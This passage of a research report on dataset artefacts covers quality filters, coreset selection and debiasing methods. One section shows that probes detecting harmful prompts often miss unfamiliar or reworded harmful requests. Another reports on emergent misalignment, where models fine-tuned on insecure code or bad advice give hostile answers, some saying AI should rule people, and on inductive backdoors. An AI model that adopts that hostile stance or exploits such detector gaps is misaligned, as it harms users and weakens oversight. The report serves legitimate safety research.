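The text a quality filter rates as good depends on the sample used to train it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built a filter like the one OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to American school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary prizes.

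In *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues examined what such a filter selects for. If the filter works well, a model trained on the documents it selects should at least become better at predicting the good documents. They found that the model improved on benchmarks but not necessarily at predicting the good documents.

The explanation lies in what the classifier measures. Let h(x) be how common a kind of page x is in the good set and w(x) how common it is on the web. With equal numbers of each in training, an ideal classifier gives the score

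score(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + w(x))

The filter ranks pages by h(x)/w(x), which measures how common they are in the good set relative to the web, rather than by h(x) alone. Suppose long explanations make up 50% of the good set and 10% of the web, while exam questions make up 5% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 5 and 50, so the filter takes exam questions first, although they are a small part of the good set. The researchers point out that a strict cut-off can discard much of the good set itself. In this invented example, the model would improve on exam-like benchmarks but not in its grasp of long explanations.

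Nait Saada and colleagues also made text of varying quality by shuffling its words to different degrees. Models trained on progressively cleaner text behaved very differently from models trained on text filtered more and more strictly. The researchers conclude that the filter doesn't capture a meaningful notion of quality. It may still capture what matters to a developer who cares only about the benchmarks. This holds as long as the benchmarks resemble the work the model will do, which is the assumption in question throughout this report.

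### Detectors for harmful prompts

Among current practices, detectors test the four premises most directly, because they are ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. Many of them are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a larger model. These activations are long lists of numbers that the language model computes while processing a user's prompt, and the probe uses them to classify the request as harmful or harmless. Probes take almost no compute to run. If the language model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, a probe might be able to learn it from a few hundred labelled examples.

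In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked whether this happens. They trained two probes on each of seven open models from three families, for 14 probes in total. Both probes used harmless prompts from Alpaca, but each used a different set of harmful prompts. They tested every probe on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three datasets it wasn't trained on.

| Test prompts | What they contain | Accuracy of the 14 probes |
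|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same sources | Harmless and harmful | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | Harmless only | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful only | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful only | 0.4–43.4% |

The paper summarises this as a loss of 15 to 99 points, but the losses differed sharply between harmless and harmful prompts. The probes lost between 4 and 21 points on the unseen harmless set and between 56 and 99 on the two unseen harmful sets. They classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever the prompts asked for.

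The training data made this easy, because each probe's harmless and harmful examples came from different collections, as with the COVID-19 films. A word-count classifier, which does not use the language model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts, and mostly above 95%. Even activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text, were enough to score 94% to 98%.

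A matching score does not prove that the probes relied on the same features as the word counts. The team had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to ask for something innocent while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb, for instance, became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these innocent prompts correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts as well, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned certain alarming words and the phrasing typical of the harmful collections. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a probe that labels most unfamiliar prompts harmless will do well on unfamiliar harmless ones.

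When asked whether a prompt was safe, three of the language models were right on at least 96.5% of each of the four datasets tried. The probes had access to the activations of models that could do the task, but still learned something else. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failing of probes in general, but it may equally be a failing of the training data, since every probe had only two narrow sources to learn from.

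### More sources, and harder negatives

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes trained on many more sources. He works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. His collection has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering direct requests for harm, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads. He trained the probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

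A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. That is a serious loss, but an AUC of 0.912 is far from the collapse in the earlier study, so a varied training set seems to help a great deal.

The two results differ less than they appear to, because they use different measures. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Fomin's probe ranked prompts well overall but flagged only 43% of HarmBench's prompts at its usual threshold. Performance on a given new dataset was also hard to predict. On one set of hidden instructions, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

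Eleven of the datasets contained only harmless or only harmful prompts, so recognising the dataset would be enough to tell whether a prompt was harmful. A classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so it did not depend on the one-sided datasets.

Fomin then looked for the features responsible. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a larger number of more readable features. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the detector, 28% on one model and 44% on another lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. He calls these features dataset shortcuts. Switching off the 14 he had found on Llama changed the AUC by only a tenth of a point, because other features took over. He does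 not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset made the detector slightly worse. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about harm, so one can't simply remove the first.

Another way to weaken the clues is to choose harmless examples that look harmful. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on it for four models. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on types of prompt they had not seen, so they evidently used more information than the words alone.

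On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but that the test's makers had judged safe. So careful pairing reduced the reliance on alarming language but did not eliminate it. Tsatsos had only 450 training prompts, and a larger set built the same way might do better.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the same training examples but added a short instruction after the user's prompt, so that the probe would read the model while it was classifying that prompt. This raised the AUC on unseen datasets by up to about four points on average, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The probe ranked prompts about as well when the instruction named two undefined classes, A and B, as when it named malicious and benign, so the gain can't come from adding words about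 attacks. The gain was small for one of the three model families, which had little room to improve.

### Would a million labels settle it?

If probes fail because they have too few examples, a larger training set should fix them. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how more labels affect probe performance, using between 32 and a million labels on 20 models. Public datasets were unsuitable for this because word counts alone reached an AUC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them, and on half of those 14 a probe already reached 0.90 with 32 labels.

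They built six datasets of their own from pairs of examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, the user asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and in the other, which makes passable stage money. The error of a probe, which they define as 1 minus its AUC, followed two regularities. With plenty of labels it settled at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

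E(N) = A × N^−α

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, in billions. For judging whether statements are true, with the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the size of the model cut the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the error was

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B was 3,400. The term 0.5 is the error of guessing, and the last fraction is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has still to cover. For a model of 7 billion, 10,000 labels give an error of about 0.14 and a million give about 0.10. Beyond that, more labels of the same kind make almost no difference.

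Each dataset has 36,000 test examples that the probe did not train on, but they were constructed in the same way as the training examples, so they are not an external test. For the tasks about facts, the test uses relations that are absent from training, such as whom a person married, which makes it harder and fairer than a random split. For harmful requests, the researchers kept only the individual pairs apart. A developer can use the laws to predict how well a probe will do on more data of the same sort, but not how much of that performance will remain when the source changes. The laws therefore neither contradict nor address the work of Wang and colleagues.

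*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit, though its purpose is different. It reports that more elaborate probes can beat simple ones by up to 10% on some kinds of harmful prompt, measured on the test portion of the dataset that supplied the training prompts. This is a reasonable way to compare designs, but a probe that fits the dataset more closely may also fit that dataset's peculiarities more closely.

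Wu and Wei had Claude, Anthropic's model, write pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with instructions to keep as many words the same as possible within each pair. A program counted the words that kept appearing on one side and told later sessions to use them on the other. Even so, by the end "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side. For "own", the difference was 14,815 pairs in the other direction. A further round of editing roughly halved both figures, out of more than 520,000 pairs. Crowd workers had shown a similar habit a decade earlier, when they put "nobody" into the contradictions they wrote.

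### Narrow training with broad effects

The last set of results fits the argument less well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other topics. On eight questions picked for the purpose, about 20% of its answers were plainly hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

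A model trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The code was equally bad whether or not the user had asked for it, so the difference came from what the answer implied about whoever gave it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about sport, even in models with only half a billion parameters. Up to 40% of the answers from models trained on this advice were misaligned.

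Every answer has the same fault, so the flawed code can't predict one label rather than another, as an artefact would. The closest parallel is the set of faces in which everyone had black hair. At least two rules fit the examples equally well: write insecure code when asked for code, or be an assistant that harms its users. The subset contains no question that would distinguish these rules, and a held-out test on more coding requests wouldn't distinguish them either.

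To see why training favours the broader rule, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared it directly with the narrow one in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. A model learned to confine its bad advice to one field only when they penalised it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty it learned the general rule, which fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable when they disturbed the model's internal numbers. This looks related to simplicity bias, though a background is simple for a small image network because of how pixels work, while "a harmful assistant" is probably simple for a language model because it already learned that character in pretraining.

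If so, pretraining helps protect against bad subsets but also supplies broad patterns that a few thousand narrow examples can call up. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) give a harmless-looking case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. The model often answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century, and in one answer it named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. A developer who took bird names from an old field guide to save on labelling could produce the same effect by accident. Counting how often each word appears with each label would not reveal the problem, because every example comes from the same period.

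## Choosing and correcting a subset

Curation did harm in the case of the old bird names, but developers curate data because it usually helps. The strongest objection to the argument is that if well-chosen data generally produces models that generalise better, artefacts may be only an occasional side effect of a good practice.

### When chosen data wins

*SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of building a training set for ImageNet's 1,000 categories by training more than 130 models. The first set was ImageNet itself. The second came from OpenImages, which crowd workers had labelled but nobody had filtered further. Two more came from LAION, one by searching for pictures similar to ImageNet's and the other by matching captions to category names. An image generator produced the last two.

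| Training set | Images (millions) | ImageNet validation | Five external tests | 11 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 | 77.9% | 33.4% | 41.2% |
| LAION, by picture | 0.8 | 59.6% | 23.2% | 41.1% |
| LAION, by caption | 1.0 | 55.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| OpenImages | 1.2 | 42.3% | 21.8% | 44.1% |
| Generated from ImageNet's pictures | 1.2 | 25.2% | 11.4% | 39.2% |
| Generated from category names | 1.2 | 23.7% | 10.1% | 35.9% |

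The validation column favours ImageNet, because it is a held-out test for ImageNet and an external test for the other sets. The next column, a fairer comparison, averages five tests that include ObjectNet, the rebuilt ImageNet test and a set of sketches. ImageNet still leads there by a wide margin, so its slow and expensive voting did produce better training data for recognising those categories. The lead disappeared when Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 11 other tasks, where OpenImages did best.

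Size mattered less than one might expect, since the smallest set came second or third in every column. The researchers attribute OpenImages' poor validation score to categories with very few images. When they mixed it with ImageNet in various proportions, accuracy correlated more closely with the number of these categories than with the total number of images.

These sets came from different places, so the comparison doesn't show whether part of a collection can beat the whole. Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataS3* with five collections: street trees, wildlife photographs, household objects, underwater video and driving footage. They defined four deployments for each collection, such as identifying trees in one city, and picked a subset by hand for each deployment. These subsets beat the full collection in 18 of the 20 deployments, although they contained on average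 4% to 20% of the data.

The abstract reports gains of "up to 51.3%", meaning percentage points. In the first of the four cities, accuracy on street trees rose from 35% to 86% when the model trained on 70,000 chosen images instead of all 781,000. But the chosen images were the ones from that city, so the result shows the value of labelled data from where the model will be used. The collection had no images from Los Angeles, so the team used trees from San Francisco and San Jose, and accuracy on Los Angeles trees rose from 16% to 38%. Gains elsewhere were often small, at most three points for the wildlife photographs.

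The team had picked these subsets using locations and other records that users of the benchmark don't receive. They also tried two automatic methods that chose subsets using only a sample of unlabelled images from the deployment. Training on one method's subsets beat training on the full collection in six of the 20 deployments, and the other method's did so in four. In the second city, accuracy fell from 48% with all the data to 11% and 14% with the two methods.

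If a model will only ever identify trees in one city, the look of that city's streets may also be a valid clue to the species, though it would be an artefact elsewhere.

### A theory of when less is more

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out mathematically when training on a smaller set should give better results than training on the full one. They studied a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. In their model, one set of weights, w\*, gives the true labels, and another, w_g, gives the training labels, which may be wrong. They use a third, w_o, to measure how hard each example is. An example is hard if its total under w_o is close to zero, so that a small change would flip the predicted label.

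The quality of the training labels depends on ρ, the cosine of the angle between w_g and w\*:

share of wrong labels = arccos(ρ) / π

If the angle is 30 degrees, one label in six is wrong. More examples from the same labeller don't help, because the errors are systematic. The labeller relies partly on a feature unrelated to the truth, which makes that feature an artefact.

The main theorem compares ways of keeping the same fraction of the data, when examples are plentiful and the judge of difficulty is excellent. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the training labels are also excellent, while keeping the easiest is best if the labels are flawed. In a calculation with the 30-degree labeller and a perfect judge of difficulty, about 4% of labels are wrong in the easier half of the data and about 30% in the harder half. Keeping the easier half therefore removes most of the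 errors, and much of the artefact's influence with them, which may explain why easy examples work better when labels are flawed.

In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues compared training on only the hard examples with training on the full dataset, for small and large datasets and for good and bad labels. Keeping only the hard examples worked better when the dataset was large and the labels were good. In the other three cases, using the full dataset worked best.

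They also tested the theory on ImageNet, using a network to label the pictures and score their difficulty. Keeping the easy examples worked better when this network had trained on 160,000 pictures. When it had trained on 1.2 million, keeping the hard examples worked better, and the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels.

Their application to language models is less well supported. They cite s1 as a case where less is more, because it scored 56.7% on the AIME with 1,000 chosen examples and 53.3% with all 59,000. The difference is one problem in 30, and in the comparison described earlier, the model trained on the full set solved one more problem. They also cite gains on hard AIME questions from training on more data, but 114,000 examples led to worse results on those questions than 10,000, and the examples came from different collections.

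The objection is therefore right that curation can improve a model, but the improvement depends on knowing where the model will be used or having good labels. Both the theory and most of the experiments also concern average accuracy, which can rise while a model gets worse on cases where an artefact doesn't predict the correct label.

### What happens to an artefact when a dataset shrinks

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* measures both kinds of accuracy. The researchers took ten datasets with known artefacts, eight of images and two of text, and picked coresets from each. They measured an artefact's strength by the bias level, the largest value over all classes y and artefacts a of

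B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a)

In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds have a water background, compared with about 26% of all the birds, so the bias level is 3.67. This measure can be misleading because it also depends on how common each class is. The researchers chose equal numbers from each class where they could, and with two equal classes the level can't exceed 2. A random tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way has a level of 1.87, although the background predicts the type of bird just as well as before.

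Coreset methods usually give every example a difficulty score and then apply a rule to the scores. The study used five scores. Three come from training a network on the full dataset:

- EL2N measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the right answer.
- Uncertainty measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.
- Forgetting counts how often the network learns an example and then gets it wrong again.

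The other two use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces for each example. SelfSup groups similar examples and measures each one's distance from the centre of the nearest group, while SupProto measures the distance from the centre of the example's own class. Five rules were used to select examples: the hardest, the easiest, those nearest the median difficulty, some from every level of difficulty, or a random selection.

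Scores based on training often identified the examples that did not follow the artefact. This makes sense if networks learn the artefact first, since a waterbird on land then looks difficult even if the bird itself is typical. On a set of car pictures in which a nearby object indicated the type of car, a random tenth had a bias level of 1.92. The hardest tenth by EL2N had a level of 1.54, and the easiest tenth had a level of 2.0, which means that one type of object appeared with only one type of car. With SelfSup, an embedding score, the level was 1.92 or 1.93 whichever examples the researchers took. Embedding scores are therefore less likely either to strengthen an artefact by accident or to weaken one.

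The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. The last row is for a subset chosen using the recorded backgrounds to balance the four groups as far as possible.

| How EL2N or chance chose the images | 5% of the data | 10% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.7 (95.3) | 40.5 (95.3) | 58.2 (96.6) | 67.3 (97.3) |
| Easiest | 24.8 (94.8) | 29.1 (95.1) | 30.2 (95.2) | 26.5 (94.9) |
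| Hardest | 31.9 (85.2) | 68.5 (96.7) | 74.6 (98.0) | 73.2 (97.9) |
| Random, groups balanced | 89.0 (92.2) | 88.6 (95.6) | 83.3 (97.7) | 77.6 (98.0) |

Reducing a random training subset from 60% to 5% of the data lowered average accuracy by only two points but worst-group accuracy by more than 22. A developer who measured only average accuracy would conclude that most of the data was unnecessary.

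The hardest examples did well at 10% and above but failed at 5%, despite having the lowest bias level. To find out why, the researchers balanced the groups and took random, easy or hard examples from each. The bias levels were the same, but the hard examples gave the same or lower worst-group accuracy. Very hard examples are often mislabelled or so unusual that they teach the model little. Dropping the hardest 3% helped in several cases where the original rule had failed badly, but no rule worked everywhere.

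Training on the hardest 40% of examples by EL2N gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on a random 40% on six of the ten datasets, equal accuracy on one and lower accuracy on three. On the toxic comments, a model trained on the hardest 10% had an average accuracy of 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels. Presumably many of those comments had wrong labels, or at least labels that contradicted the usual pattern.

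The researchers suggest choosing difficult examples, provided that the coreset is large enough for the model to match the average accuracy of one trained on a random coreset of the same size. In their own CelebA results, meeting this condition did not protect the worst group. The task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the artefact. Training on the hardest 40% of examples gave a higher average accuracy than training on a random 40% (94.9% against 93.4%) but a much lower worst-group accuracy (38.3% against 58.9%).

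### Sampling at random before labelling

The simplest remedy is to draw examples at random from all those available before labelling, then have people label every one drawn. The selection rate is then the same for every combination of label and attribute, so the fraction in the selection formula equals 1 and the selection adds no correlation. This works even if the developer doesn't know what the artefacts might be.

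The method works only if the labellers can't skip examples. If they drop the doubtful pictures, selection depends on the picture again, as it did in ImageNet's voting. A developer can instead keep these pictures and record the labellers' disagreement.

Random sampling also copies whatever correlations the pool has, so a random sample of the combined pneumonia films would still have linked the disease to the hospital. Random sampling is also inefficient for rare cases. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. A simple random sample of 240 would contain about three of these on average, with a 6% chance of containing none.

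Sampling more heavily from one label, as case-control studies do, helps when the disease is rare. But if the rare cases are combinations of label and artefact, the developer has to know about the artefact to look for them.

### Correcting an artefact that someone has identified

Once a developer knows the artefact and has recorded it for every example, they can balance the groups so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. In the earlier example, the smallest of the four groups had 100 examples, so the developer can keep 100 from each, which discards 1,600 of the 2,000. They can instead repeat examples from the smaller groups, or weight the examples so that all four groups count equally during training.

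Balancing a subset can help a lot. On Waterbirds, training on a balanced 5% of the data, about 240 images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40%. Larger balanced sets did worse because there were too few waterbirds on land to keep the groups equal. But balancing isn't always better. On the toxic comments, a balanced 40% scored 72.0% in the worst group, compared with 77.4% for a random 40%.

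Balancing also removes any real link between the attribute and the label. If cows stand on grass more often than camels do in the pictures the model will be used on, a model trained on balanced data loses a useful clue. To undo only the link that selection added, the developer would weight each example by one over its selection rate, but these rates are usually unknown.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the training objective instead of the data. It minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

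minimise over the model's weights: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_G

Here L_g is the average loss, a measure of error, in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each step it multiplies that weight by e^(η × L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.2. If η is 1, one step moves the weights to about 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse group's loss counts three times as much as the other's in the next update.

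Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Once the network has memorised all 56 waterbirds on land, that group's training loss is close to zero, which leaves the algorithm almost no error to correct even if the network misclassifies new ones. Sagawa's team, who made Waterbirds, found that group DRO needed stronger limits on the network or shorter training. The method can also give too much weight to a group whose losses are high only because its labels are wrong.

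Retraining the last layer needs much less labelled data. The developer first trains a network as usual on data that contains the artefact. They then freeze everything except the last layer, the linear step that turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and retrain that layer on a small balanced set. Only this set needs records of the artefact. The idea is that a network often learns the core features in ordinary training even when its predictions rely on the artefact, so reweighting those features may be enough.

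A new last layer can't recover the core feature if the network never learned it. The retrained layer is in effect a probe, and if the balanced set is narrow, it can also pick up a second artefact from that set, as the probes for harmful prompts did.

All these methods are harder to use when there are several artefacts, because each additional yes-or-no artefact doubles the number of groups. One version of the car dataset has two artefacts, the background and the nearby object, and its smallest group has ten images out of 8,000. Even with the groups balanced as far as possible, the worst-group accuracy for a 40% coreset was only 50.4%. With two labels and ten artefacts there would be 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty in most datasets.

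### A test on medical images

Some methods try to remove the artefact from the network's internal representation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods with simple rebalancing. In one experiment, networks learned to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from CheXpert films. The researchers chose the training films so that 95% showed either men with the condition or women without it. One test set had the usual mixture of patients, and another reversed the training pattern.

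The rebalancing method repeats films from the rare groups. In the adversarial method, a second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal representation, and training changes the representation so that this classifier fails. The remaining methods split the representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two parts, which each method measures differently.

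The researchers also checked how accurately a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the representation used for diagnosis, with 50% accuracy being ideal. In a second experiment, they used networks to look for drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans to which they had added an artificial filter as the artefact.

| Method | AUC, usual chest films | AUC, reversed chest films | Sex identified | AUC, reversed retinal scans |
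|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| The same with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Splitting, mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

On the reversed chest films, ordinary training did slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the loss, and the gap between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between repeated runs. Adding distance correlation seemed to help more on the retinal scans, although the rebalancing results there also varied a lot.

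Müller and Berens conclude that the combination is the most reliable choice. The chest results support a slight preference for rebalancing, which is simpler and did about as well. Rebalancing left more information about sex in the representation, which could matter if someone later fine-tuned the network on other data. But a network can represent a patient's sex without using it to diagnose them.

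The benefit also depended on how strong the artefact was. On handwritten digits where line thickness predicted the label, no method helped much until the match between thickness and label reached about 85%. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. A weak artefact may not be worth correcting, although the results on chest X-rays were less regular. Every method in the comparison used recorded values of the artefact.

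### When nobody has identified the artefact

Training on counterfactual pairs can weaken artefacts that nobody has thought of. To make a pair, a person edits an existing example as little as possible so that its label changes. "The pizza was amazing" might become "The pizza was greasy". The developer then trains on both. Any word the person didn't change, such as "pizza", now appears equally often with each label. Contrast examples are made by the same sort of editing, but researchers mainly use them as tests. A model that relies on an unedited word will give both sentences the same label and get one of them wrong.

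The method doesn't protect against artefacts in the edits. If writers usually reverse a review by adding "not", that word becomes a strong clue to the label. Wu and Wei's pairs of harmful and harmless requests had this problem with "never", even though a program was used to detect such words. Writing the pairs is also slow, and someone has to check that each new label is right.

Some data comes in natural pairs. Each patient in the breast MRI study had slices with a tumour and slices without one. Taking equal numbers of both from every patient would have made the scanner, the patient's ethnicity and anything else that stays the same across a patient's slices useless for predicting the label. The developer wouldn't need to know which of these the network could detect. For images without such pairs, a developer can paste the object onto different backgrounds, but then they have to know that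 the background is the problem.

Adversarial filtering removes examples that are suspiciously easy. AFLite, a method from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns every example into an embedding.
2. The algorithm splits the data at random many times, and each time trains a simple linear classifier on one part and tests it on the other.
3. Each example gets a score, which is the share of tests in which a classifier labelled it correctly.
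4. The algorithm removes the examples with the highest scores and starts again, until few easy ones remain or the dataset reaches a chosen size.

The reasoning is that a linear classifier can use only simple patterns, so an example it always gets right probably contains a superficial cue to the label. The filter can find such examples without anyone identifying the cue. But an example can also be easy because its core feature is clear, and the filter treats a clearly visible cow the same as one the classifier can identify only from the grass.

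Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 300 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and the filter removes the 7,000 most predictable. It will remove hardly any of the mislabelled examples, so the error rate rises from 3% in the full set to almost 10% in the remaining 3,000. The coreset results for very hard examples suggest that this can do real damage.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to separate the two reasons why an example might be easy. Their starting point is a theorem about early training. Let α be the share of examples that follow the artefact, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the artefact and the core feature. If

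β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

then for some time at the start of training, every example that follows the artefact has an expected loss below log 2, which is the loss from guessing, and every example that breaks it has a loss above log 2. An ordinary difficulty score based on these losses therefore reflects the background more than the bird. The proof covers a simplified model of wide networks, but the researchers saw the same order of learning in a standard network trained on Waterbirds.

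The method trains two networks, the first of which is meant to learn only the artefact. After each pass through the data, the method weights every example by e^(−loss / median loss), so an example the first network has already learned keeps a weight near 1, while one with three times the median loss drops to 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on whatever that network learned first.

The researchers then freeze the first network and train the second, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second's outputs. Where the artefact already gives the right answer, the second network has little left to learn, so it mostly learns the core feature. Each example gets two scores, one for each network, based on its total loss during that network's training. The total loss is a proxy for how much the network has to memorise the example, which takes a lot of computation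 to measure directly. The algorithm uses both scores to choose informative examples, some that follow the artefact and some that contradict it.

Fazla and Hashemi report that ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. They also report better results than methods that use recorded groups. Their method doesn't need those records, but it assumes that the artefact is easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature is easier, the first network will learn that instead, and the second will treat the feature the developer wants as the bias. Backgrounds and give-away words probably satisfy the assumption, but a subtle difference between two hospitals' films might not.

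Two separate scores could also guide more selective pruning. Fazla and Hashemi cite a study in which even a few examples with a simple artefact and a complex core feature made a model rely mainly on the artefact. In Waterbirds, these might be half-hidden waterbirds on open water, where the background is much easier to learn than the bird. A developer could remove only those examples and keep nearly all the data. But the model would then train on fewer half-hidden birds, which may also appear in use.

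Pruning can't help if every example follows the artefact. When every tumour slice came from one kind of scanner and every tumour-free slice from another, removing any number of slices would have left the correlation perfect. Balancing, group DRO and retraining the last layer on the same slices would have failed too, because two of the four combinations of scanner and label had no examples. The only remedy is to collect new examples that break the pattern.
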